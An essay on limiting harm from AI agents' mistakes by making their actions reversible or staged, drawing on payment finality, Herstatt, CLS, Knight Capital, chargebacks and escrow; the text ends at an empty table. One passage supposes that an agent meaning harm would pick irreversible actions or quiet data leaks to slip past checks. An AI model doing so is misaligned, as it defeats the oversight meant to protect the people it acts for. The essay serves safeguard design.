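# Making AI agents' actions reversible instead of gating their decisions: what finance shows

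## What it means to undo an action, and where a safeguard can sit

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as by running commands, sending messages or making payments. Each request it makes to a program or service is a tool call. People who deploy agents can limit the damage from an agent's mistakes by checking each action before it happens, or by setting up the agent's environment so that someone can hold back or undo a bad action. Finance has long used both approaches. Banks ask a second person to approve large transfers and treat a settled transfer as final. Card networks let a payment through in seconds and give buyers a way to force the money back later, called a chargeback.

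Suppose a small firm has given its agent access to the company email and a payment service, and an employee asks it to pay the caterer's $480 invoice and email them a receipt. The agent opens the invoice, finds the amount and bank details, and makes a tool call to the payment service, which creates a record. Stripe's developer page *The Outbound Payment object* describes one such record, which includes the amount in cents, the destination account, an expected arrival date, a status, and a true-or-false field named "cancelable". The status starts as "processing" and changes to "posted" once the money has left the account. The $480 reaches the caterer's account some time after the tool call. The agent sends the receipt with a second tool call.

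An agent that converts dollars to cents twice when making a $480 payment will write 4,800,000 in the amount field and pay $48,000. An agent that reads a forged invoice will pay the right amount to a stranger. In both cases the payment service works correctly, because it does what the call requested.

### Before the action, before the effect, after the effect

A gate is a check that an action must pass before it takes effect. A person, a fixed rule or another model can do the checking. For the invoice, a rule might compare the amount in the tool call with the amount on the document, or the firm's bookkeeper might have to approve the payment. *Cancel an Outbound Payment*, from the payment service GoCardless, lists a "pending approval" state, in which the payment is recorded but waits to be approved. If the bookkeeper spots the extra zeros at this stage, no money has moved and there is nothing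 to repair, but the gate offers no further protection once the bookkeeper approves the $48,000.

Staged execution puts the safeguard between the action and its effect. The system records the action's effects in a separate place and makes them real, in a step called the commit, only after a review or a delay. A payment scheduled for Friday and an email saved as a draft both work this way. In *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, the blogger miclchen observes that most services carry out an agent's calls at once, and proposes a layer between the agent and these services that would stage most calls. Emails would become drafts, deletions would become moves to the trash, and chat messages would wait in a queue until a person or another AI had reviewed the batch.

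Staging overlaps with gating when a reviewer must approve the commit, but the agent keeps working while its effects wait, and the reviewer sees the payment and the receipt side by side. Even when nobody has to approve anything, the delay gives people time to notice a problem. Staging also creates a new kind of error, in which the agent treats the scheduled payment as done and emails the caterer a receipt for money that has not moved.

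Once an action has taken effect, two remedies remain. Restoration uses a saved copy to return to the exact earlier state. A compensating action, such as a refund, is a new action that offsets the earlier one without erasing it.

What either remedy can do depends on what it is applied to. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context and beliefs, which are data that a program can always restore to an earlier point, from the changes the agent has made to the world, which may or may not be reversible. Resetting the caterer's agent to its state at nine o'clock this morning erases its memory of the payment but does not return the money. The agent may then pay the same invoice again because it does not remember paying it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories over long periods, distinguishes between repairing a stored fact, a half-finished workflow, and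 an outside effect such as a payment or a deletion. Rollback of any kind was the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and rollback of outside effects was rarer still.

### Finality and the undo window

Finality is the legal and technical point after which nobody can revoke a payment or trade. The standard wording comes from *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, published by the CPMI, a committee of central banks that sets rules for payment systems. It defines final settlement as an "irrevocable and unconditional transfer" of an asset, or the discharge of an obligation, and calls it "a legally defined moment". The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Securities Settlement Facilities* (2024) use almost the same words. The moment matters because if a bank fails at noon, every payment whose status at noon is unclear will be disputed.

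The undo window is the time during which someone can still cancel or reverse an action. At GoCardless, an instant payment can be cancelled while the company verifies the details or waits for approval, and a future-dated payment can also be cancelled while it is scheduled. The window closes once the payment's state changes to "executing". The company offers no recall for money sent to the wrong recipient or in the wrong amount, because the money is then in the recipient's bank account and out of the company's reach. The payer cannot edit a waiting payment, and has to cancel it and create a new one to correct the amount.

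Email has no legal finality, but it has a technical equivalent. According to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*, a user can choose a cancellation period of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, so Gmail in effect stages every message for up to half a minute. The University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* tells the university's users that they cannot recall a message after this period. In the caterer task, the firm could schedule the payment for Friday and have days to cancel it, but it could not recall the receipt once thirty seconds had passed after the agent sent it.

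### Why a refund is not a restoration

Suppose the firm had instead paid the caterer by card through Stripe. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* describes several ways to undo a payment, and which one applies depends largely on how soon someone acts. Before the payment completes, the caterer can cancel it at no cost. Shortly after the charge, a refund may go through as a reversal, in which case the charge drops off the firm's card statement and Stripe withholds no fee. After that, a refund appears as a separate credit roughly five to ten business days later, and Stripe does not return the caterer's original processing fee.

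In this last case the firm has its $48,000 back, but the mistake still has effects. The card statement has two extra lines, and the caterer has paid a fee. Somebody at the firm saw the $48,000 charge and may have spent the afternoon on the phone about it. Refunds can also fail, for instance if the receiving account has closed, and then the caterer has to find another way to return the money.

Database designers recognised this difference long before AI agents existed. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) distinguished actions that a computer system can undo from "real" actions that it cannot, such as dispensing cash or moving an aeroplane's wing. After a transaction commits, he wrote, only further transactions can alter its effects. If an employer underpays someone, for example, it corrects the error with a second payment, which Gray called a compensating transaction. He noted that accountants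 also never alter the books, but annotate the error and add a correcting entry.

On this account, one can always compensate for a settled payment. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which proposes a way to make agents' work on a computer screen recoverable, instead lists a completed financial settlement as irreversible, though it counts a cancellation message after a mistaken notification as compensation. It also warns against interfaces that give users the illusion that they can undo everything. The two views differ less once we consider who has to act. No one can revoke the settled payment, but the recipient can choose to send the money back. An honest caterer will do so, but someone who forged an invoice will not, so in practice that payment cannot be compensated for this way.

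### Three conditions for exact restoration

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by how far someone can reverse them, and gives three requirements for a true return to the earlier state. First, a full record of that state must exist, either in a version history or in a copy the system made before the action. Second, the actor must already have the authority to write that state back without anyone else's intervention. Third, no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Meeting one requirement doesn't guarantee meeting the others. For example, an audit log may hold a complete record of the earlier state without giving anyone the power to restore it.

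While the payment to the caterer is scheduled, it meets all three conditions. The firm's balance is on record, the firm can cancel without asking anyone, and the caterer has received nothing. Once the payment executes, the second and third conditions no longer hold. The money is in the caterer's account, which the firm has no right to debit, and the caterer may have spent it. The first condition still holds because the bank has a record of the balance before the transfer, so better records would not help the firm. The firm has lost authority over the money, at a moment it could foresee and could have postponed by choosing a later date.

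The receipt fails differently from the payment. Within Gmail's cancellation period, it meets the conditions as the payment does. After that, it fails the second condition because the firm cannot delete the message from the caterer's inbox. Even if the firm could, the receipt would still fail the third condition, because the caterer may have read it. This hardly matters for a receipt, but it would matter a great deal if the agent had attached the wrong file, such as the firm's payroll. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, whether or not the sender can delete the stored message.

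Even where all three conditions hold, restoring an earlier state can erase work that other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on text files. An agent edited a file, a second edit followed, and the researchers then restored the copy saved before the agent's change. In all eight trials, the restored file matched the saved copy byte for byte, but the later edit was lost. A merge procedure, which removes the agent's edit and keeps the rest, succeeded in the four trials where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. In the four where they changed the same line, it left the file as it was. These tests were small and staged, but the problem is general, and Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for software engineers, includes the same warning about restoring shared data.

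Resetting the firm's bank balance to this morning's figure would erase the $48,000 mistake, but also every customer payment that had arrived since. A correcting entry fixes the mistake and leaves those payments alone. In a ledger that many people write to at once, this kind of compensation is often the only remedy that does no new harm. Microsoft notes, however, that compensating steps can fail and sometimes need a person to finish them. Its guide also advises engineers to identify the irreversible steps in advance and place them after all the critical checks. For the caterer's invoice, that would mean sending the receipt only once the payment has posted.

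### The decision or its consequences

Gates, staging and reversal all take money and attention, and a firm that deploys an agent has limited amounts of both. For the same effort, is it better to improve the agent's decisions or to make their consequences reversible? miclchen asks nearly this question and starts with a deliberately naive formula. Let p be the probability that a check catches a bad action, and r the share of actions that someone can reverse. Harm occurs only when the check misses a bad action and no one can reverse it, so the risk scales as (1 − p)(1 − r).

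If an agent makes 100 bad tool calls in a year, the check catches 90 of them, and half of all actions are reversible, then five bad calls do lasting harm. Raising the catch rate from 90 to 95 per cent would cut that to two and a half, and so would raising the reversible share from 50 to 75 per cent. The choice between them therefore depends on which costs less.

It rests on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that a check is equally likely to miss reversible and irreversible actions. miclchen expects otherwise, because the actions that are hardest to catch, such as a quiet leak of information, may be the ones that reversal helps least, and an agent that meant harm would pick an irreversible action on purpose. The forged invoice poses the same problem even though the agent means no harm. A bookkeeper is most likely to approve this kind of mistake, because the forger designed the invoice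 to look right, and the money goes to the recipient least likely to return it.

The other assumption, that a reversible mistake does no harm, is wrong when nobody notices the mistake in time. A mistaken payment of $48,000 scheduled for Friday is fully reversible until then, but nobody will know to cancel it unless somebody checks the list of scheduled payments by Thursday.

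## The case for final payments

A right to take money back protects the payer at the recipient's expense. If the firm could recall its $480 for a week, the caterer would have to leave the money unspent until then or risk having to find another $480. This is a nuisance for one invoice but a more serious problem for banks, which pay each other enormous sums every day, often with money they received from another bank a few hours earlier. Since at least 1974, people who run payment systems have argued that such payments must be irrevocable.

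### Herstatt Bank and the right of recall

Bankhaus Herstatt was a medium-sized German bank that traded heavily in foreign currency. Each side of a currency trade usually pays in the country that issues the currency it owes, so a bank that bought dollars from Herstatt paid Deutsche marks in Germany and received the dollars in New York some hours later. Galati (2002) recounts in *Settlement risk in foreign exchange markets and CLS Bank* that the German authorities closed Herstatt at 3:30 pm on 26 June 1974, when the New York markets had just opened. Some banks had already paid their marks irrevocably. Herstatt's correspondent in New York, the bank through which it paid out dollars, then stopped all payments from Herstatt's account. Herstatt had an estimated $200 million of trades still to settle. Bankers now use "Herstatt risk" to mean settlement risk in currency trades, the risk that one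 side pays and the other does not.

Banks that could have recalled their marks would have lost nothing, but the loss would have fallen on someone else, such as Herstatt's other creditors or any bank to which Herstatt had passed the marks on. The episode is therefore weaker evidence against finality than it first appears.

New York soon introduced its own right of recall. *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt Bank* (Norman, 2015) reconstructs the events from letters and minutes. New York banks first held back their payments until the relevant accounts had enough money, and on two or three days the clearing ran until one in the morning. According to Galati, transfers through the city's payment system fell by about 60 per cent over three days. On 1 July the New York Clearing House, the association of banks behind that system, let its members recall a payment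 on the morning of the next business day. A bank could now pay without waiting, because it could take the money back if the matching payment never came.

Banks rarely used their right to recall payments. An official of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York counted two or three recalls a day, all of small banks' payments. Even so, London's clearing banks refused recallable payments from continental banks. Their chairman, Sir John Prideaux, telexed New York about "severe financial and commercial repercussions" and asked the banks there to resume paying "without any conditions concerning the right of recall". The Dutch bankers' association sent a similar request a week later. The London bank Schroders reported that raising six-month deposits now took half a day instead of five minutes.

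We cannot tell from these records how much harm the right of recall did by itself, because Schroders blamed Herstatt, and a bank's collapse would have frightened lenders under any rule. The New York banks had adopted the rule to keep the clearing going. But whatever the damage, the London bankers had a point, because no recipient could be sure of any payment until the next morning, even though senders recalled only a few a day.

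### A chain of three banks

Suppose Bank A pays Bank B $60 million, and B uses the money to pay $65 million it owes Bank C. Then A revokes its payment. The table shows each bank's balance in millions of dollars.

| | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the day | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| A pays B 60 | 40 | 70 | 20 |
| B pays C 65 | 40 | 5 | 85 |
| A revokes its payment | 100 | −55 | 85 |

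Bank B is $55 million short, although it made no mistake and had the money when it paid C. If it cannot borrow that much by evening, it defaults.

Giving B the same right of recall can simply move the shortfall to C, a bank that never dealt with A. If C has kept the money when B revokes its payment, B returns to 10 and C to 20. But if C has lent $80 million to someone else, it has only 5 left, and the revocation takes it to −60. B and C can protect themselves by leaving incoming money untouched until the right of recall expires, but if every bank does this, payments stop.

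AI agents could create such chains quickly. If the caterer also uses an agent, and that agent pays suppliers as soon as money comes in, the firm's mistaken $48,000 may have been passed on several times by lunchtime.

### Settling at once and settling together

Many older payment systems between banks made the day's payments final only when the system closed. Real-time gross settlement instead settles each payment individually during the day and makes it final immediately. If Bank A's $60 million payment to Bank B becomes final at 10:15, B can pay Bank C at 10:16 without worrying that A's payment will be undone. Banks need more cash during the day, however, because their incoming and outgoing payments no longer cancel out before settlement.

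Fast settlement within one country would not have protected Herstatt's trading partners, because their marks would still have left before the dollars arrived. Galati notes that a bank delivering yen in Tokyo could wait up to 12 hours for its dollars. Record-keeping made the problem worse, and a 1995 survey by central banks found that more than three days could pass between when a bank could no longer cancel its own payment and when it knew for certain that the other currency had arrived.

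The remedy was payment versus payment, in which each currency moves only if the other does. Securities markets use an equivalent, delivery versus payment, in which the shares move only if the cash does. A group of large banks set up CLS Bank to settle currency trades, and it began operating in September 2002. Its members send it the money they owe on a strict morning timetable, and it settles each trade by crediting the buyer and debiting the seller of a currency at the same instant. Each member must keep an overall balance of at least zero across all its currencies, so that CLS can pay the others if that member fails.

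In the terms used for AI agents, CLS stages both payments and commits them together. A bank no longer needs a right of recall in case its partner fails to pay, because its own money moves only when the partner's does. CLS does not protect against a mistake in the trade itself. If an agent orders ten times too many dollars and both sides have the funds, CLS will settle the wrong amount.

The arrangement is still incomplete after half a century. *Uncovering FX settlement risk* (Conway, Drehmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that 36 per cent of the $14.2 trillion in currency obligations settled on an average day in April 2025 went through payment-versus-payment systems. Another 10 per cent, or $1.4 trillion a day, had no protection, mainly because the other party had no access to such a system or the system did not handle that currency pair or type of trade.

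### What the law makes irrevocable

The main international standard is Principle 8 of the Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures, which the CPMI and IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, issued in 2012. It requires "clear and certain final settlement" by the end of the day on which a payment is due, and during the day or in real time where necessary. Operators must also define the point after which a participant can no longer revoke an unsettled payment. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties* (2012) use almost the same wording for the firms that stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets.

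An operator's rulebook cannot guarantee finality if insolvency law overrides it. Under a "zero-hour" rule, a company's insolvency is backdated to the start of the day, which voids every payment it has made since then. This protects creditors from payments a failing company makes in its last hours. In a payment system, the rule produces the result in the last row of the table. If Bank A fails at four in the afternoon, its liquidator can demand back the $60 million it paid Bank B that morning, leaving B $55 million short.

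Finality laws therefore exempt payments inside designated systems from zero-hour rules. The European Union's *Directive 98/26/EC on settlement finality in payment and securities settlement systems* (1998) makes payments that entered the system before the insolvency binding on everyone (Article 3), bars participants and third parties from revoking a payment after the moment set in the system's rules (Article 5), and stops insolvency from having retroactive effect (Article 7). Australian law gives similar protection. The Reserve Bank of Australia explains that nobody can unwind a transaction settled on the day of an insolvency merely because of the insolvency.

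Finality under the directive rules out restoration but permits compensating actions. According to the preamble, the victim of a fraud or a technical error may still claim the money back, provided that the claim does not revoke the payment within the system. In the example, A could sue B for the $60 million, but B's payment to C would stand and B would not be short of money that afternoon.

In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have enacted, governs transfers between banks. Under New York's version (New York State Senate, *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order*, 2025), a sender can cancel an order if the bank receives notice in time to act before accepting it. After acceptance, the sender can cancel only if the bank agrees or the payment system's rules allow it.

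Once the recipient's bank has accepted the order, the grounds are narrower still. The payment must have been unauthorised, or the sender must have made one of three mistakes: paying twice, paying someone who was not entitled to the money, or paying too much. Operators of payment systems cannot add to this list through their rules.

The agent paying the caterer could easily make all three mistakes. In each case the recipient's bank may agree to cancel the payment but normally doesn't have to. If it agrees, it can recover the money from the recipient only as far as the law on mistaken payments allows. Citibank had to rely on that law after it mistakenly paid Revlon's lenders in 2020. The sender must normally cover the bank's losses and legal fees from the attempt to cancel, even if it fails.

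### Knight Capital

Stock exchanges make an exception to finality by cancelling trades at clearly wrong prices. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US shares, showed how small that exception is.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a botched installation. A technician put new order-routing software on seven servers but missed the eighth, which still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the switch that had once activated this function, so when customers' orders reached the eighth server, the old function split them into smaller orders and sent these to the market. It should have stopped after filling each customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that kept count and had not retested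 the rest.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Knight first put the loss at $440 million, and the SEC later put it at over $460 million. According to *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012), the loss seems to have arisen because Knight's buying had driven prices up and it then had to sell the shares at lower prices.

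The New York Stock Exchange reviewed trades in 148 stocks (Reuters, *NYSE says reviewing trades in 148 symbols*, 2012) and cancelled trades in six. According to a notice quoted by NPR, it cancelled only trades at least 30 per cent away from the day's opening price. One of the six stocks was Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the day before and reached $14.76.

The threshold came from rules that the SEC (2010) had approved after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when many share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The exchanges had cancelled trades at least 60 per cent away from earlier prices, but they chose that figure after the crash, which added to the confusion. The new rules set the thresholds in advance. When an error affects 20 or more stocks, exchanges cancel trades at least 30 per cent from a reference price. For five to 19 stocks, the threshold is 10 per cent. Exchanges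 might therefore have cancelled more of Knight's trades if its software had disrupted fewer stocks. A separate provision for malfunctions covers only the exchanges' own systems, so it did not apply to Knight's software.

Over the weekend, Knight asked the SEC for relief but did not get it. Its chief executive, Thomas Joyce, said afterwards that "by any definition this was an error" and that he would have liked "more flexibility" (Lincoln Daily News, 2012). The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, said there was "not a good reason to socialize the losses" (Financial Planning, *Schapiro*).

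Cancelling more trades would have hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 shares at $10 and sells them to Knight at $10.50, for a profit of $500. If the exchange cancels only the sale, and the price drops to $9.50 once Knight's orders stop, the trader still owns the shares and has lost $500. Several firms raised this danger when the SEC consulted on the 2010 rules. Four commenters wanted exchanges to correct the price of bad trades instead of cancelling them, which would compensate the losing side without leaving anyone holding shares they thought they had sold.

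The case also supports finality because Knight could easily have prevented the error. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have caught the missed server. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, and nobody acted on them. One internal account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop further orders. Knight's attempt to restore its systems made the problem worse, because removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked activated the old function on those as well.

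Joyce's complaint still has some merit. Knight's shareholders lost about 70 per cent of their equity and other firms had to rescue the company, while some traders on the other side gained from prices they would never otherwise have got. A rule that leaves the loss with whoever caused it gives large firms a strong reason to test their software. It does less for a small business that cannot inspect the agent it has bought and cannot survive one bad payment.

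### Fraud and the checks before payment

Finality helps a thief for the same reason it helps the caterer. LexisNexis' *Cancellation And Amendment Of Payment Orders* (2019) discusses a Pennsylvania law firm that a hacker tricked into wiring $580,000, and calls the cancellation rules "quite bank-friendly". A payment to a fraudster may well meet the legal grounds for cancellation, but by the time the banks agree to cancel it, the fraudster has usually moved the money.

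Defenders of finality reply that fraud should be caught before the payment. Current rules on instant payments take this approach. The European Union's Instant Payments Regulation, adopted in 2024, requires banks to deliver instant payments in euros within ten seconds, day and night. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number, and warn payers of a mismatch before they authorise the payment. Customers can set a maximum amount per payment or per day. In the United States, payments through the Federal Reserve's FedNow service are also final. As with most stablecoin transfers, a sender who makes a mistake can only ask for the money back.

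These checks would help with the caterer's invoice. A limit of €1,000 would block a payment of €48,000. The name check would flag a forged invoice unless the forger had opened an account in the caterer's name. But a mismatch only produces a warning, which the payer can ignore. An agent told to pay the invoice might ignore it, so the firm would have to configure the agent to stop at any mismatch and ask a person.

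## The case for reversible payments: chargebacks, holds and escrow

A buyer who can never get her money back has to settle every doubt before she pays. Suppose a woman asks her AI agent to buy a $200 office chair, and the agent finds one at an online shop new to both of them. They can check the price and read the reviews, but nobody can know in advance whether the chair will arrive. She can still order it safely if she can get her money back when it doesn't.

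In *Build the Undo First*, Safahi (2026) concludes from a career in payments that "speed is only safe when there is a way back". Card users and their banks can void a charge before it settles, hold it if something looks wrong, or dispute it afterwards. Safahi argues that people would never have trusted the system with so many payments without these options. Developers, in Safahi's view, should build similar ways to undo actions before they let AI agents buy, book or send anything.

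Dispute volumes suggest that making payments reversible can be cheap. Chargeflow's *Visa Chargeback Dispute Rules, Fees & Time Limits (2026 Playbook)* (2025), a guide from a company that helps merchants fight disputes, puts Visa's traffic at 281.3 billion transactions in the year to September 2026. Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35 per cent more than in 2019. The two periods don't quite match, but roughly one payment in 2,500 leads to a dispute. If each dispute cost $100 to handle, the average would be four cents per payment, far less than paying a person to review every purchase.

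This sum makes reversal look somewhat better than it is. It leaves out bad payments that nobody disputes, and card payments also pass a quick automatic check at the start, which keeps the number of disputes down. Safahi's history is also hard to test. India's UPI and Brazil's Pix each carry billions of payments a month, although their users have much weaker rights to reverse a payment they authorised, so strangers evidently can trade without chargebacks. A safer claim is that chargebacks move the risk of dealing with an unknown shop from the buyer, who knows almost nothing about it, to the shop's bank, which chose to take it on as a customer.

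### How a card payment goes through

A card payment involves the buyer, the bank that issued her card, the merchant and the merchant's bank. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard carries messages between the two banks and writes the rules they follow.

When the agent enters the card details, the merchant's bank asks the buyer's bank to approve the payment, a step called authorisation. The buyer's bank checks the card and the available credit, and if it approves, it reserves $200 of her credit limit. No money has moved yet. The merchant then captures the payment by claiming the reserved amount, usually when it ships the goods. Over the next day or two, the banks settle what they owe each other, and the merchant's bank pays the merchant, less its fees.

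### What the buyer's bank owes her

If something goes wrong, the buyer complains to her own bank. For credit cards in the United States, Regulation Z's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, gives her 60 days to send a written notice, counted from when the bank sent the first statement showing the charge. Billing errors include charges by someone with no authority to use the card, and goods that came late, went to the wrong place or never arrived. They do not include complaints about the quality of goods she has accepted.

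When a cardholder disputes a charge, the bank must acknowledge her notice within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles or 90 days, whichever is shorter. She does not have to pay the disputed amount until the bank resolves the dispute. Meanwhile, the bank may not try to collect the amount or report her as a late payer for withholding it, though it may count the amount against her credit limit.

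The right to withhold payment does not help someone who paid by debit card, because the money has already left her account. Regulation E, which covers consumers' debit card payments and other electronic transfers, relies on provisional credit instead. As America's Credit Unions' *Provisional Credit under Regulation E* explains, a bank or credit union has 10 business days to investigate an alleged error, or up to 45 days if it credits the customer's account in the meantime. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures and Consumer Liability Limits for Unauthorized Electronic Fund Transfers* adds that the customer must have full use of the credited money during the investigation, although the bank may sometimes hold back up to $50. If the bank finds no error, it can take the credit back.

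Regulation E also covers fewer problems than Regulation Z. NAFCU, a trade association of credit unions, points out in *Disputed Territory* (2020) that only Regulation Z lets customers recover money for goods that never arrived. A debit-card buyer whose chair never arrives therefore has to rely on the card network's rules.

Those rules often allow more time than the law does. Visa (2024) gives the buyer's bank 120 days from the processing date to dispute a fraudulent online payment. If a merchant goes bankrupt before delivering, the 120 days start on the last date the buyer expected to receive the goods, with a limit of 540 days after the transaction, according to Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language*.

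### How the merchant can answer

If the buyer's bank accepts her complaint, it files a chargeback. In Mastercard's *Dispute Resolution Cycle*, the chargeback transfers the amount from the merchant's bank to the buyer's bank. If the merchant's bank contests it, for example by sending proof of delivery, a "second presentment" transfers the money back. The buyer's bank can then give up or continue to arbitration, where Mastercard decides who bears the loss.

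Visa uses a similar exchange for complaints about goods and for processing errors. The merchant's bank has 30 days to respond with evidence. The buyer's bank then has 30 days to open pre-arbitration, a last attempt to settle the matter between the banks, and the merchant's bank has 30 days to answer. If they still disagree, the buyer's bank has 10 days to ask Visa to rule. Visa (2017) introduced these periods to give both sides the same time to respond. The merchant gets less than 30 days because its payment processor needs some of that time. Adyen, a large processor, gives merchants 18 days in most countries but, according to Chargeflow, only nine for most disputes in the United States and Canada.

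Visa uses a shorter process for fraud claims. It first assigns the loss by automatic rules, and a merchant's bank that disagrees must open pre-arbitration itself. Unlike in a dispute about delivery, the merchant does not get the money back while it contests the claim.

When a buyer denies making a purchase, the merchant can defend the sale by pointing to two earlier purchases on the same card that nobody reported as fraud. Under the 2024 rules, these must be more than 120 days old and must match the disputed purchase in device or internet address and in at least one other detail, such as the delivery address. If a buyer's AI agent shops from a cloud server, its purchases may match neither the device nor the internet address of those she made herself, which would make it harder for an honest merchant to defend the sale.

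### A $200 chair from order to refund

The table follows the office chair through a Visa dispute. The buyer pays by credit card, and both banks act within their time limits.

| Day | What happens | Where the $200 is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent orders the chair and the buyer's bank authorises the payment | Reserved on her card |
| 1 | The shop reports that it has shipped the chair, and captures the payment | Still with her bank |
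| 3 | The banks settle, and the shop's bank pays the shop | With the shop |
| 14 | The promised delivery date passes | With the shop |
| 30 | The buyer sends her bank a written notice | With the shop, but she need not pay her bank |
| 35 | Her bank files a chargeback and gives her provisional credit | With her bank, which took it from the shop's bank |
| 50 | The shop's bank responds with a delivery record | With the shop again, while her bank funds her credit |
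| 75 | Her bank opens pre-arbitration, because the record shows a delivery to another town | With the shop |
| 100 | The shop's bank accepts the loss and collects from the shop | With her bank, and her credit becomes permanent |

The same $200 moves between the banks four times, on days 3, 35, 50 and 100. The agent chose a bad shop, and the buyer lost some time and got no chair, but she never had to pay. Nobody had to predict on day 0 how the shop would behave.

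If the shop's bank had refused on day 100, her bank could have asked Visa for a ruling. Visa charges $600 for one, three times the price of the chair, so neither bank has much reason to go that far over a single purchase.

If both banks had used all their time, the request for a ruling could have come as late as day 135, but Regulation Z requires the buyer's bank to decide her claim by day 120. After that, the bank cannot take back a credit it gave her for the error, even if new evidence shows that the chair did arrive. The official commentary covers this rule under the heading "Finality of error resolution procedure". The buyer needs her refund to become final at some point, for the same reason that the caterer needs an ordinary payment to become final.

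### Debits from bank accounts

Businesses in the United States also collect payments, such as monthly gym fees, directly from customers' bank accounts. Most of these debits go through the automated clearing house, a network that handles payments in batches. The business's bank sends the debit, and the customer's bank can return it.

The deadline for the customer's bank to return a debit depends on whose account it is. Nacha's *Return Efficiencies* (2026) sets out the network's rules and some proposed changes. In general, a return must reach the business's bank by the opening of business on the second banking day after settlement. If a consumer says that she never authorised the debit, the limit is 60 calendar days. She signs a statement saying so, and her bank must promptly put the money back in her account. Nacha also requires the bank to send the return by the sixth banking day after it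 has reviewed her statement, so that the business learns of the problem while it may still be able to stop a shipment.

A firm has far less protection. If an AI agent gives the firm's account details to a fake supplier, and the supplier debits $48,000, the firm's bank normally has only the two banking days to return the debit. After that, it can do so only if the supplier's bank agrees. The rules are written for businesses that check their accounts daily, which a firm with one part-time bookkeeper may not do. Nacha has proposed moving some returns up to the next banking day from September 2028, so the collecting business would learn of them sooner.

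When the agent sends the caterer money through the same network, instead of letting the caterer collect it, the firm has to ask for the payment back. If the amount was wrong, the firm's bank can send a reversing entry within five banking days of settlement. This is a new debit to the caterer's account, so it fails if the account is empty. The firm's bank can also ask the caterer's bank to return the payment. The caterer's bank must answer within ten banking days, but it may refuse.

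### Holds and delayed payouts

A right to take money back is of little use once the recipient has spent it. A hold keeps the money recoverable by preventing the recipient from spending it until the hold is released.

Card authorisation already works as a hold. A hotel might hold $300 when a guest arrives and capture $260 when she leaves, and the other $40 becomes available to her again. If a merchant never captures the payment, the hold lapses, usually after five to ten days for an ordinary online purchase and about a month for hotels and hire cars. During the hold, the merchant has not been paid, and the buyer cannot use the held part of her credit limit or, with a debit card, her balance.

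Cheque holds protect the bank that accepts a deposit. A cheque is an instruction to another bank, which may refuse to pay because the account is empty or the cheque is forged. Under Regulation CC, the US rule on access to deposits, a bank must normally let the depositor use the first $275 on the next business day and the rest on the second business day. It can usually wait about five business days longer if it has good reason to doubt the cheque, and also for any part of a day's deposits above $6,725. New accounts can face longer holds.

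If a cheque comes back unpaid a week after its hold ends, the bank can still take the amount back from the depositor. Fraudsters exploit this by posing as customers. One might send a firm a forged cheque for $5,000 against a $2,000 bill, then ask the firm to wire back the extra $3,000. The firm sees $5,000 in its available balance and sends the wire. When the cheque bounces, the bank takes back the $5,000, but the wire is final. An AI agent that treats an available balance as settled money could easily make this mistake, because the balance is correct when the agent checks it.

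Delayed payouts serve the same purpose for card payments. A processor typically pays an established merchant a few days after each sale, but may make a new merchant wait a week or two for the first payout. It may also keep a rolling reserve. If it holds back 10 per cent of each sale for six months, a shop with monthly sales of $50,000 will eventually have $30,000 in reserve to cover refunds.

The reserve matters most when a merchant fails. The merchant's bank must honour chargebacks even if it can't collect from the merchant, and bankrupt merchants produce many chargebacks at once. Visa saw a large increase in claims for undelivered goods when businesses collapsed during the COVID-19 pandemic. But a reserve also ties up honest merchants' money. The $30,000 might otherwise have paid for stock, and a new business may find it harder to spare than an established one.

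### Escrow

In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until both sides have done what they promised. Suppose the caterer buys a used oven for $6,000 from a seller in another state. They agree on a price, a delivery date and five days for inspection. The caterer deposits $6,000 with an escrow company, which tells the seller it has the money. The seller ships the oven. If the caterer accepts it, or lets the five days pass without objecting, the company releases the money to the seller.

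If the caterer rejects the oven, the caterer normally has to return it to the seller before getting the money back. If the two disagree about its condition, the escrow company usually does not judge who is right. It keeps the $6,000 until they agree or an arbitrator or court decides, and it can hand the money to a court if the dispute drags on. The contract sets the deadlines, so they vary much more than those for cards.

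Escrow protects the seller better than a card payment does. The seller knows before shipping that the money exists and that the caterer cannot withdraw it alone. Once the company releases it, the seller does not face months of possible chargebacks. For an AI agent, the deposit corresponds to staging an action, and the release corresponds to committing it once a condition is met, in this case the oven's arrival. Escrow adds a fee and a delay to every sale, including honest ones, so it makes sense for an oven but little sense for a $12 lamp. Somebody must also be able to verify the condition. Both sides can look up a delivery, but they may argue for weeks over whether an oven is in "good working order".

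### The mechanisms side by side

The table compares the mechanisms under US rules and common commercial practice.

| Mechanism | What it delays | How long reversal stays possible | Who decides | Who is out of pocket meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
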